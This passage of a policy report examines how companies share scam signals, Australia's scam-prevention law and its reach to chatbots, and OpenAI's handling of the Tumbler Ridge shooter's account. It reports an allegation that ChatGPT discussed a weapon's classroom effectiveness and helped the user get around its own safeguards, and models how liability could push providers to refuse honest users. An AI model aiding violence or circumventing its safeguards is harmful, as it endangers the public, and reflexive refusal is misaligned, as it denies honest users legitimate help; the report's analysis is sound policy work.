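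A match with a shared signal doesn't prove that an account belongs to a scammer, because people also post scam links to warn others. Lantern's participants therefore have to investigate and find a breach of their own rules before they act. After confirming one scammer's account, a company can look for others that share its links or payment card.

Finally, the recipient can report back to the sender. ThreatExchange has a "saw this too" reaction, which recipients can use to confirm that the address turned up on another service. The reaction doesn't show how many accounts the recipient closed or whether anyone lost money.

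Salivio describes a case from the months before the 2026 football World Cup. Visa noticed unusual payments and web domains and told Meta about them through the GSE. Meta then found and removed a network of fake Facebook pages promoting fraudulent World Cup websites. Salivio doesn't say how many pages were removed or how much money was saved, but the case shows that a payment company's evidence can help a social media company find scam pages it had missed.

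### What an AI provider could give and use

Web addresses are the safest signals for an AI provider to share because they usually contain nothing about the victims. Scammers reveal addresses when they ask for help with a site's code or instruct a chatbot to send people there. The GSE, FIRE and Lantern all handle web addresses.

Phone numbers need more care, because a number in a scammer's request could belong to the scammer or the target. Date Bait's scammers kept lists of their victims. If a provider automatically extracted every phone number from such a list and shared them with WhatsApp, it would be reporting the victims as suspects.

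The most urgent signal to share is a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet named in a demand for money, because the bank or exchange may be able to freeze it before the next victim pays. The account may belong to a money mule who was also deceived, so the bank would still have to investigate. The GSE already handles wallet details. FIRE would be a poor route because it was set up to carry information from banks to Meta.

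Scripts are harder to match because a model can reword a message for every target, as the Fish Food posts showed. An invented law firm's name or an unusual hashtag is likely to stay the same for longer than the sentences around it. ThreatExchange accepts search patterns as well as fixed text, so a provider could share a pattern that finds the firm's name near the words "activation fee".

AI providers can also collect signals from users who ask about suspicious messages, without having to catch the scammers themselves. The Global Signal Exchange (GSE) takes screenshots from scambaiters, people who deliberately waste scammers' time, and uses AI to extract web addresses, phone numbers and wallet details. ChatGPT users send OpenAI similar material when they ask whether a message is a scam. With users' consent, a provider could share the scammers' details. People who are checking a message may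 not have paid yet, so these signals could arrive earlier than reports from victims.

Signals could also help a provider find scammers among its own users. If a bank reported a web address, the provider could search its records for that address and check why each user had mentioned it. Someone who asked Claude to write the site's "withdraw your profits" page is much more likely to be a scammer than someone who asked whether the site was genuine. Under zero data retention, the provider could search only new requests.

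A website address shared by another company could help an AI provider protect potential victims even if it didn't lead the provider to a scammer. If a user asked about the site, the model could tell them that a bank had reported it. A mistaken report would still hurt an honest business, but nobody would lose their account because of it.

### Which AI developers take part

The table gives the AI developers whose participation public sources support. Others may take part too.

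| System | Members | AI developers | Main data | Who decides what happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | Technology and payment companies, fraud specialists, public bodies | Google, Meta, Microsoft; OpenAI has pledged to join in | Web addresses, phone numbers, wallets | The sender chooses the recipients, who choose how to respond |
| FIRE | Banks and Meta | Meta | Banks' information about scams, including web addresses | Meta investigates and acts on its own services |
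| Lantern | 35 technology and financial companies | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft | Web addresses, account details, image fingerprints, keywords, AI prompts | People review signals before sharing them and before acting on them |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Ways round safeguards, attacks on models, dangerous capabilities | Members share voluntarily and in confidence |

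OpenAI's position in the Global Signal Exchange (GSE) is unclear. A partner list from autumn 2025, in the GSE's *A global clearing house for real-time sharing of scam and fraud signals*, included Google, Meta and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In December 2025 the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2025), which helped to found the GSE, announced that OpenAI had joined the alliance, but this did not make OpenAI a member of the exchange. In 2026 OpenAI and 10 other companies signed an accord against online scams, which Anthropic did not sign. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* reports that the signatories will exchange signals with the GSE. There are no published figures for signals from OpenAI.

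The GSE's data describe the tools of a scam, such as a website or a wallet, and no public account of the GSE mentions a category for misuse of AI models. An AI provider could still contribute, because a bank that wants to block a fake site needs the address and some reason to trust the report, but does not need to read the prompt that the address came from.

Companies can share evidence from AI models through Lantern. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists OpenAI among the participants, and companies shared 32,729 keywords and AI prompts through Lantern in 2025. The Tech Coalition doesn't say how many of these were prompts. Companies also shared 5,641 signals tagged as related to AI-generated abuse material, up from 327 in 2024. All of these signals were web addresses from social media companies, and the most common kind led to apps that make fake nude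 images of real people. For 2026, the Tech Coalition planned a working group for companies with AI services and wanted more signals from them.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the only one of the four designed specifically for AI developers. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named its six member firms in testimony in June. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates the agreement to March 2025 and lists three categories of information: weaknesses in models, threats, and capabilities of concern. Weaknesses include jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. Capabilities of concern are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

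The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* defines threats as attempts to manipulate AI models or gain unauthorised access to them. The hackers who used stolen API keys would fit that definition. A romance scammer who pays for a subscription and asks for translations might not. The update mentions neither scams nor influence operations, though members may still discuss both subjects elsewhere. OpenAI's warning to Anthropic about the operator in Kenya shows that AI developers exchange information about propaganda, but neither company has said whether the warning went through the Forum.

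Members have also used the Forum to protect their businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through it to detect competitors who collect a model's answers to copy its abilities. The companies have a stronger commercial reason to share evidence of copying than evidence of romance scams, because copying costs them money while a scam's losses fall on the victim. Still, the reported cooperation shows that rivals can exchange information about suspicious accounts when they want to.

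### What the published results show

The Forum says its members have "successfully shared" information in all three categories, but it publishes no counts. The operators of the other systems have published enough for readers to compare the signals with the results.

| Exchange | Signals | Reported result | Result per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE pilot | 185 web addresses | About 20,000 accounts removed | 108 |
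| Singapore's contribution to the GSE | 180,000 | More than 30,000 fraudulent entities removed by Meta | 0.17 |
| Lantern pilot with payment companies | 1,935 | 108 investigations | 0.06 |
| Lantern in 2025 | 983,602 | 31,504 accounts acted against | 0.03 |

The figures for FIRE and Lantern measure different things, so the ratio between them (108 ÷ 0.03) doesn't show that FIRE is thousands of times as productive. FIRE's 185 addresses came from NatWest and Metro Bank during a six-month pilot, according to Banking Exchange's *Meta Partners with UK Banks To Launch Scheme to Tackle Fraud*. Banks hear from customers who have lost money, so they can supply a short list of sites with strong evidence against them. Meta could then use each address to look for connected accounts. The pilot exposed a large concert ticket scam in the UK and the US, and a few networks of that kind could account for most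 of the 20,000 removals. Meta (2024) announced the total in October 2024, and no newer public results show whether the rate lasted as more banks joined.

Lantern's figure is low partly because 96 per cent of its signals in 2025 were web addresses or hashes of images and videos. A hash is meant to find copies of a file, so a figure that counts only accounts leaves out much of its value. Companies also acted against 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. With those included, companies took about eight actions for every 100 signals.

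The Singapore figure is probably too low for another reason. Salivio reports that GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, had contributed 180,000 signals by July 2026, but Meta's removals cover only October 2025 to February 2026. Meta based those removals solely on the agency's signals, which makes them better evidence than a total that mixes several sources. Meta might still have found some of the same accounts later without help.

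Like ban counts, these ratios do not measure how much harm the companies prevented. Individual cases can be better evidence. In one Lantern case, Meta shared signals about a network that appeared to be selling child abuse material. The payment company Block used them to find 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service, which it closed and reported to the authorities. Police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests. The Tech Coalition says the payments would have been difficult to recognise without Meta's signals, which is plausible because a transfer for abuse material can look like any other transfer.

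Results are also hard to compare over time. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* counted action against 102,082 accounts. The 2025 figure was 69 per cent lower, even though more companies took part. The Tech Coalition warns that companies keep changing how they process signals and count results. It also says that companies have been sharing fewer account details, which made up less than 1 per cent of the signals in 2025. That may explain part of the fall, since an account name probably leads to an account more directly than an image hash does.

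### Signals that are old or wrong

Scam signals lose value quickly because criminals replace their websites and phone numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the remaining scam sites go offline every three days. Of the sites in a batch of signals, 79 per cent would still be online after one day, 20 per cent after a week and 0.1 per cent after a month. In this example, a company that processed signals once a week would spend most of its effort on sites that no longer existed.

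Signals are more useful when companies receive them quickly. By July 2026, the GSE had nearly finished testing a service that sends members each signal as soon as it arrives. Lantern is encouraging companies to prioritise recent events, and its rules require them to delete signals after a set time. Companies removed 44,210 signals in 2025, about 2 per cent of the signals Lantern held, some because of this time limit and others for different reasons.

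Old signals may be more useful to an AI provider than to an advertising platform. When a fake site goes offline, its adverts stop working, but the scammer who wrote it may use the same ChatGPT account to write the next one. An investigator who searches the last 30 days of records for the site's address could find that account.

A company can also make a signal last longer by sharing several details about the same actor, which is why the Tech Coalition is asking companies to share several signals about each offender. If a recipient had a 30 per cent chance of matching each of a web address, a phone number and an email address, and the chances were independent, it would have a 66 per cent chance of matching at least one (1 − 0.7³). Scammers who change all three at once would reduce that advantage.

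Another response is to look for patterns. The GSE used seven keyword patterns to track World Cup scams, and it says all 12 of the fake domains in a later FBI warning were already in its data. This is encouraging but weak evidence of early detection, because the FBI probably chose domains that people had already reported, which were also the most likely to be in a large database. Salivio doesn't say how many legitimate football sites matched the patterns, or whether any member had blocked the 12 domains before the FBI's warning.

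Wrong signals can spread through a sharing system as easily as correct ones. If one security company mistakenly reports an honest shop and two others copy its list, a bank may see three reports and assume they are independent. The risk grows as systems combine more sources, and the GSE grew from 60 data feeds to 95 in July 2026. Each record should therefore show where the information first came from.

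*Legal Frameworks, Data Conventions and Access Controls Animate eCX Trust Architecture* describes another remedy, used in an exchange run by APWG, an anti-phishing industry group. Members can change each signal's confidence score as they learn more, and the system records each change. An investigator can share an uncertain address early, and others can lower its score if it turns out to be harmless.

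Lantern relies more on human review, but that isn't practical for every system. Microsoft has taken in 160 million signals from the GSE for its automated fraud defences. Spending one minute reviewing each would take about 2.7 million hours, or roughly 1,500 people working full time for a year. A sensible compromise would be to let software show a warning or delay a payment, while a person reviews any decision to close an account.

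Legal pressure could undermine that review. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that companies might feel obliged to act on every signal and so start acting automatically. It recommended quality checks on signals and suggested that outside auditors might eventually examine the database.

### Companies that only receive and companies left out

In 2025, 15 of the 31 companies in Lantern shared signals, up from eight the year before. The other 16 only received signals or did nothing. The Tech Coalition named eight companies that were not yet contributing regularly, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom. Naming them puts some pressure on them to contribute, although new members may need time to train staff.

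A company that receives signals without sharing any can still protect people by using them to remove offenders, and the sender loses nothing. But if many companies wait for others to investigate, there will be few good signals to receive.

Lantern's rules let financial companies receive signals but not send any. The Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern* explains that this was one of the safeguards for users' rights during the pilot. A payment company that confirms a case of sexual blackmail therefore cannot use Lantern to tell Snap or Meta which other accounts received money from the same person. FIRE has the opposite imbalance. Although its name includes the word "reciprocal", its published results concern information that banks gave Meta. The Edge Singapore reports that Meta wants to use the GSE to send partners information about what it takes down, which would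 give banks more in return.

Smaller companies often lack the staff to take part. Lantern accepts only companies that have trained teams to investigate signals and that meet its legal and security requirements. These conditions protect users but are hard for a start-up with ten employees to meet. Most participants handle signals manually through a web page, and only five connected their own software to ThreatExchange in 2025. The Tech Coalition offers non-members free tools and advice through a programme called Pathways. Six Pathways companies became full members in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, including Stability AI, which makes image generators. However, Tech Coalition members don't automatically get access to Lantern.

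An intermediary can spare small companies much of the work of connecting to a signal exchange. Sims reports that Cifas, a British fraud prevention organisation, has connected intelligence from nearly 800 UK organisations to the Global Signal Exchange (GSE). A small lender can send its evidence to Cifas without hiring someone to manage its own connection to the GSE.

Small AI companies have no equivalent yet. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, but intends to start with other developers of the most advanced models. A scammer banned from ChatGPT could move to a small company that hosts an open-weight model, and that company might have no way to receive OpenAI's signals. It might also not want them, because acting on them would mean banning paying customers.

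Some of the gaps are between countries. Tarre (2026) reports in *Global Signal Exchange hailed as fraud sharing model* that a study of 37 systems for analysing financial crime data found that most focus on their own country. A system limited to Indonesian banks could have helped Date Bait's victims, but it would have had no direct access to OpenAI's evidence. Australian law requires some companies to share information about scams. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued for clearer legal protection for companies that share voluntarily.

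### Finding out what happened to a signal

Without feedback, a company can keep sending useless signals for years. Lantern does not require participants to report results, but 26 did for 2025, some only through an annual survey. The Tech Coalition wants to collect results in a standard form within ThreatExchange throughout the year. In June 2026 the GSE added software that lets members send feedback in bulk, along with charts that summarise it.

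The content of feedback matters as much as the amount. Suppose an AI provider sends a social media company 1,000 web addresses from scammers' prompts. The company finds no trace of 900, had already removed the accounts behind 60, finds new scam accounts through 30, and decides that the other ten belong to honest businesses. A "saw this too" reaction would not distinguish the 60 from the 30, so the provider could not tell how much its work had added. A full reply would also show that one in ten of the matched addresses was wrong, and the provider could look for the cause.

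The 60 known cases are also valuable, because a company can use this kind of overlap to estimate its detection rate. Here the social media company had already found 60 of the 90 real scams, or two thirds, by itself.

In one Lantern case, Meta's signals led Roblox and Discord to new accounts but also matched some that both companies had already removed. The Tech Coalition plans to count such matches in future.

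## Australia's law on scams for banks, telecoms and online platforms

Companies join exchanges such as the GSE and Lantern by choice, and a member can receive signals without sending any. Australia's *Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation) will require banks, phone companies and large online platforms to act on suspected scams, report them to a regulator and compensate victims when the company has broken the rules. The Act came into force in February 2025, but most of its duties start on 31 March 2027, and they will probably not apply to the companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

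### What companies have to do

The Act applies to sectors that the government designates. Each company in a designated sector has six sets of duties. The last column shows which of two penalty levels applies if a company breaks them.

| Duty | What the company must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Adopt anti-scam policies and targets, which a senior officer reviews each year | Lower |
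| Prevent | Take reasonable steps to stop people using its service for scams, not just act on other companies' warnings | Higher |
| Detect | Look for scams during and after the event, investigate suspicious activity within 28 days, and identify affected customers | Higher |
| Report | Tell the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) about suspected scams | Lower |
| Disrupt | Take reasonable steps to stop a suspected scam and prevent further losses | Higher |
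| Respond | Let people report scams and complain, and join an independent complaints scheme | Higher |

Several of these duties begin when a company has "actionable scam intelligence", which means reasonable grounds to suspect that activity on or connected with its service is a scam. The test is objective, so a company can meet it even if none of its staff were suspicious, as long as the information it held would have made a reasonable person suspicious. The Act's examples of such information are web addresses, phone numbers, social media profiles, digital wallets, bank account details and customers' complaints. Companies already exchange much the same signals voluntarily.

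A scam can be over long before a 28-day investigation ends, but companies have a duty to disrupt it while they are still investigating. They can pause a suspicious account immediately. The account's owner can't sue over a pause during those 28 days if the company acts in good faith, keeps its response in proportion to the evidence, and promptly reverses any mistake. This protection makes it less risky for companies to act on an uncertain signal.

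Companies must send their intelligence to the ACCC. The ACCC may then pass it to other companies in the designated sectors, the police, government bodies that work on scam policy, and foreign police or anti-scam regulators that promise to protect the information. The list doesn't include companies outside the framework, so if a bank reported the address of a fake investment site, the ACCC could use this power to warn Meta, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

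The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) puts the higher maximum penalty at A$50 million per breach. A large company can face more, because a court can instead impose three times what the company gained from the breach or, if the court cannot determine the gain, 30 per cent of the company's turnover during the breach. The lower maximum is a fifth of the fixed amount, or 10 per cent of turnover. A company that fails to report a suspected scam therefore risks a smaller penalty than one that fails to disrupt it.

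Victims complain to the company first, and can then go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free and independent service. They also have six years to sue for losses that a breach caused. The ACCC can sue on their behalf if they consent. If several companies broke the rules, the court decides how much of the loss each should pay.

### What was in force by late 2026

The government designated banks, phone companies and digital platforms as regulated sectors in the *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework—Regulated Sectors) Designation 2026*. It took effect on 23 May, according to *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, HSF Kramer. The digital platforms covered are social media, instant messaging and internet search.

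In its *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026), Australia's Treasury proposed exempting small platforms. The rules would cover only services that have at least 200,000 monthly users in Australia and belong to a group with worldwide revenue above A$1 billion. An earlier draft set the user threshold at 500,000 but required a service to meet only one of the two tests. Gilbert + Tobin expects the lower user threshold to bring in more platforms, but requiring both tests could also exclude some. For example, a messaging app with 600,000 Australian users and A$300 million in revenue would have been covered under the earlier draft but not the later one.

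Each sector will have a code with detailed duties, and compliance with it will be the main test of whether a company took "reasonable steps". The codes were still drafts in August 2026, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a web page from ASIC, the regulator responsible for the banks. Treasury's explanatory statement for the draft codes (2026) gives their planned start date as 31 March 2027, or the day after registration if that is later.

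The duty to report intelligence will take effect last. It has no force until the government makes rules on what companies must report and how, which Treasury expects by the end of 2027. The *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026*, registered on 31 August, deal mainly with exemptions and have no part on reporting. The national audit office, ANAO, found that by March 2026 Treasury had identified 15 major and 16 minor delays in its preparations. So for at least part of 2027, companies will probably have to fight scams on their own services without a compulsory system for warning one another.

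AFCA will hear disputes under the framework from 31 March 2027. It already handles scam complaints against banks, and received 6,706 in 2025–26, 12 per cent more than the year before, as Martin (2026) reports in *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*. Scammers rely on money mules' accounts, and since March 2026 AFCA has also been able to examine the bank that received the money. Even without the new duties, ASIC has secured a A$35 million penalty from a retail bank for failings in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

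Nobody can measure the framework's effect on losses yet. Australians lost A$3.1 billion to scams in 2022, about A$2 billion in 2024 and A$2.18 billion in 2025, according to figures that Gilbert + Tobin cites. Both the fall and the later rise happened before the framework's main duties took effect.

### Whether the law covers chatbots

Treasury's explanatory statement for the draft designation (2025) says the definition of a search engine is meant to include search engines that use generative AI, but not "dedicated generative AI chatbot services" that can search the internet. Google would therefore have duties for its search engine, including its AI-written answers, but probably not for its separate Gemini chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic would have no duties for ChatGPT and Claude.

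HSF Kramer found that the final designation did not change the descriptions of the sectors. The wording may have changed slightly, because the draft's heading "search engine service" is "Designated internet search service" in the final version. A regulator could argue that a chatbot with web search fits the new heading, but nothing published suggests that the government intended this.

The European Commission has taken the opposite view, deciding that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million for the strictest duties, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Those duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to the public, could lead OpenAI to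 do more about scams, but they don't give victims a refund.

Australia's draft also left out dating apps, on the grounds that messaging on them is incidental to matching people. App stores, web hosts and cryptocurrency exchanges are not in the designated sectors either. If the fake dating apps that ran on Claude had targeted Australians, the framework would not have covered the apps, the app stores or Anthropic. Only the users' banks might have had duties, and only for some of the payments.

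AI providers may still face some indirect pressure. The draft codes would require a bank or platform to make sure its suppliers act consistently with its own duty to prevent scams. A bank that builds a customer service assistant on Claude might therefore ask Anthropic for contractual promises. These would cover the bank's assistant but not a scammer who opens a Claude account.

### A scam that uses a chatbot, WhatsApp and two banks

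An invented case shows how the law would work if the government adopted the May 2026 drafts unchanged and the reporting duty were in force. A scammer uses ChatGPT to write messages from a fictional investment adviser and sends them on WhatsApp to a woman in Brisbane. She transfers A$12,000 to a money mule's account at another bank.

| Step | Company | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The scammer writes and translates messages | OpenAI | Nothing under the framework |
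| The scammer opens a WhatsApp account and contacts her | WhatsApp | Take reasonable steps to verify the new user, and monitor for suspicious behaviour without decrypting messages |
| Two other people report the account | WhatsApp | Investigate, inform the ACCC, restrict the activity in the meantime, disable the account if it confirms a scam, and notify the people affected |
| She tries to make the payment | Her bank | Confirm the payee, warn her if the payment is high-risk, and check whether it is a scam before the money leaves |
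| The money arrives | The mule's bank | Monitor the account, block it if it is associated with a scam, and help to return the money |
| She asks for her money back | WhatsApp and both banks | Work together on her complaint, and tell her about AFCA if they haven't resolved it in 30 days |

Suppose WhatsApp ignored the two reports and the mule's bank failed to block an account it had good reason to suspect, while her own bank did everything required. The government has proposed that companies in breach normally share the loss equally, so WhatsApp and the mule's bank would pay A$6,000 each. If the case went to court, the judge could instead divide the loss by responsibility. A judge who held the mule's bank 75 per cent responsible would order it to pay A$9,000 and WhatsApp A$3,000.

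If all three companies had met their duties, she would have no right to damages under the Act. The government has also proposed automatic refunds, but only for verified losses under A$3,000. The median reported loss in 2025 was A$400, so at least half of reported losses would be small enough to qualify.

OpenAI would pay nothing in any of these outcomes, even if its investigators had found the mule's account number in the scammer's requests a week before the transfer and told nobody. WhatsApp and the bank couldn't reduce their shares by pointing to OpenAI's role. HSF Kramer reports that the proposed guidelines don't allow for the role of companies outside the framework, and the Act's rules for dividing damages apply only among those who broke its provisions. The victim could try to sue OpenAI under another law, but she would have to show that it owed her a duty even though she wasn't its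 customer in that conversation.

### How Singapore, the UK and the EU divide the losses

Other governments have divided the same kind of loss differently. The table applies each government's rules to the Brisbane woman's transfer, as if she lived under them.

| Place | Who would bear the loss | What the messaging platform would pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | The companies that broke their duties | An equal share, if it broke its duties | Main duties start on 31 March 2027 |
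| Singapore | The victim, because she approved the payment | Nothing | In force since December 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Her bank and the mule's bank, half each | Nothing | In force since October 2024 |
| European Union | Probably the victim, unless her bank had failed to put adequate fraud prevention in place | The bank's refund, if the platform had ignored a report of the fraudulent content | Political agreement in November 2025; not yet in application |

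Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers phishing, in which a thief tricks people into entering their passwords on a fake site and then makes payments without their approval. The bank is first in line, and bears the whole loss if it failed in a duty, such as sending an alert about a payment. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block scam texts as required, the phone company bears the loss. If both met their duties, the victim bears it. This order makes responsibility easy to decide, but the framework excludes investment and romance scams, in which victims make the payments themselves.

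Singapore police reported total scam losses of about S$456 million for the first half of 2025, roughly 13 per cent less than a year earlier. Most of that money went to scams that the framework doesn't cover, so the fall is poor evidence that the framework worked.

In the UK, a bank must refund customers up to £85,000 when scammers trick them into making a transfer, and the receiving bank pays half, even if neither bank did anything wrong. The sending bank can deduct up to £100, and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent unless they were vulnerable. In the first months, victims got back nearly 90% of the money in eligible claims.

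The effect on the number and size of scams is much less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses to this kind of fraud rose 12 per cent in the first half of 2025, to £257.5 million, while cases fell 8 per cent. The average loss per case therefore rose about 22 per cent (1.12 ÷ 0.92). Banks may have stopped many smaller scams, or scammers may have concentrated on richer targets. The rules also give social media companies no financial reason to remove scam adverts, because the banks pay the losses.

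Gilbert + Tobin warns that Australia's proposed automatic refunds could attract scammers because they lack some of the UK's safeguards, including the exception for gross negligence. Someone could also invent a small loss to claim a refund. Independent Australia, however, objects in *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement* that many Australian victims still bear losses caused by failures by banks and regulators.

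The EU's new payment rules come closest to Australia's in making platforms pay. A bank has to refund a customer if a scammer posed as the bank, or if the bank's fraud prevention was inadequate. The bank can recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. A platform is liable only if it has been warned, so a bank that sends Meta the address of a fake advert also creates evidence for a later claim. A rule like this would rarely affect an AI provider, because few people outside a scam see the scammer's requests to the AI and could report them.

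### Whether AI providers should have similar duties

The Australian government could extend the law to AI providers without a new Act. The minister can designate other electronic services after consulting the companies concerned and considering the scams in the sector, the industry's existing efforts and the likely costs and benefits.

The best reason to include AI providers in the framework is that they can have early evidence of scams. The ChatGPT accounts of Date Bait, the Indonesian romance scam, listed victims. If those victims had been Australian and the framework had covered ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to take reasonable steps to prevent further losses, and banning the accounts might not have been enough. Designation would also allow the ACCC to pass other companies' intelligence to OpenAI, which could use it to find more scammers.

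A second argument is that AI providers should help cover scam losses because they profit when scammers use their products. Those profits are probably small, since a scam centre may pay for only a few subscriptions. The argument is stronger for platforms that sell adverts to scammers. Australia's law doesn't base duties on profit, since banks gain little from scams and still have some of the heaviest duties.

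Some legal scholars think rules for online services should apply to a chatbot based on what it does rather than what its owner calls it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argued that ChatGPT should face the EU's strictest platform duties because it both searches the web and stores what users provide. Verfassungsblog (2026) made a similar case for treating it as a search engine. These arguments concern risks such as illegal content and threats to elections. They support regulating ChatGPT in some way, but don't show that OpenAI should share a bank customer's loss from a scam.

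The main difficulty is that an AI provider often can't tell whether a scam took place. The Act partly allows for this, because "reasonable steps" depend on the kind of service, but an equal division of losses would not take it into account. If OpenAI had broken a duty by failing to investigate a suspicious account, it could owe a third of the A$12,000, the same as WhatsApp and the mule's bank, even though it had only translated a few messages. The proposal allows unequal shares in exceptional cases, such as when all the companies agree that one played a bigger part, but the companies with the most to lose would have little reason to agree.

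Fear of liability could also lead providers to refuse honest users. Suppose that refusing an honest request costs a provider A$1 in lost business, and helping a scammer costs it A$1,000 on average in compensation and penalties. If *p* is the probability that a request comes from a scammer, the provider saves money by refusing whenever:

1,000 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 0.1 per cent.

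At that threshold, the provider would turn away about 1,000 honest users for every scammer. If helping a scammer cost it only A$10, the threshold would be about 9 per cent, and it would turn away about ten honest users for every scammer. A provider has less reason to be strict if the law penalises it only for failing to take reasonable steps, as most of Australia's framework does. Compulsory refunds like the UK's would give providers a much stronger incentive to refuse users.

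Scammers would weaken the law further if they switched to an open-weight model or a small provider that is exempt. The proposed test for platforms counts users in Australia. This suits WhatsApp, whose users include the victims, better than an AI model, because a scammer in Cambodia can target Australians with a model that nobody in Australia uses.

Under the Act, a scam has to target a consumer of the regulated service, and consumers include anyone in Australia to whom the company "may" provide that service. On a broad reading, OpenAI would have duties towards everyone in Australia, including people who have never used ChatGPT. The government has proposed a narrower definition for banks, limited to their own customers and people who pay into or receive money from them. If it similarly limited AI providers' duties to account holders, those duties would not cover many of the people whom scammers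 use ChatGPT to deceive.

Requiring AI providers to report strong evidence of scams, without making them pay a share of the losses, would avoid some of these problems. The duty could apply when a provider's staff had confirmed a scam and found a bank account, phone number or web address that another company could act on. It would matter less if the scammer moved to another model, because a bank could still freeze the account. The provider would also have less reason to refuse ambiguous requests, since it would not have to pay for losses when it misjudged one.

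The government would still have to decide what providers must report. If every user question about a suspicious message triggered a report, the ACCC would receive far more reports than its staff could read. Limiting the duty to scams that a provider has confirmed would reduce the number, but a provider could then avoid reporting by investigating less. The duty would therefore need a minimum standard for investigations, and the reports would have to comply with data protection laws.

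## Legal and privacy limits on passing on user data

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then took her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

An automated system had flagged conversations describing gun violence scenarios, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff reviewed the account and found that it broke OpenAI's rules. They did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, so they closed the account without reporting it. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI, cites a *Wall Street Journal* finding that about a dozen employees had reviewed the activity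 and that some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI contacted the RCMP, Canada's national police force, only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. After her name became public, OpenAI found a second account that its checks for returning users had missed.

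### When a provider tells the police

OpenAI could ban users for any serious breach of its rules, but its policy allowed it to report them to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A conversation alone often can't meet that test, because someone planning an attack doesn't need to tell a chatbot where or when it will happen. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible for this reason and would now report the same account. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of users who return after a ban.

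O'Leary dated the new criteria to "several months" before the letter of 26 February, so OpenAI may have adopted them before the shooting. If it did, reviewing old bans again might have led to a report in time.

The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) adds a more serious allegation from the magazine *Mother Jones*, that ChatGPT had discussed how effective a weapon would be in a classroom and had helped the shooter get around its own safeguards. The magazine did not describe its sources. If the report is accurate and OpenAI's reviewers had seen those exchanges, the company's decision in June 2025 is much harder to defend.

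A looser test has drawbacks too, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a provider's staff review 10,000 accounts for violent talk in a year, and that ten of the users are planning an attack. Under a strict test, the provider reports 100 users to the police, including four of the ten. Under a looser test, it reports 2,000, including eight of the ten. The police then learn of four more attackers but are also sent to 1,896 more people who were planning nothing. Many people would accept that to prevent four attacks, though a visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, said in a 620 CKRM report that every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police, and that Canada had considered legislating but did not follow through. The Logic points out that chatbot conversations are far more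 intimate than the social media posts that Canada's earlier online safety proposals covered.

Canadian law had not changed by early December 2026. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June, would require operators of large chatbots to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police and how many notifications they made. The bill's text on the Parliament of Canada website would also require the regulator to publish guidelines on when operators should notify the RCMP. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. But the bill would not require operators to search conversations for threats or to report any they find.

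British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had wanted compulsory reporting, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that Sharma also asked the federal government in September to change the Criminal Code. A parliamentary committee will consider amendments to the online safety bill in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

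Cross-platform fraud differs from the Tumbler Ridge case, in which the police most needed OpenAI's information and could have visited the user or compared the warning with their own records. A scam would rarely meet OpenAI's test for telling the police, so other rules determine what a provider can tell a bank or a messaging app.

### What US law lets a provider pass on

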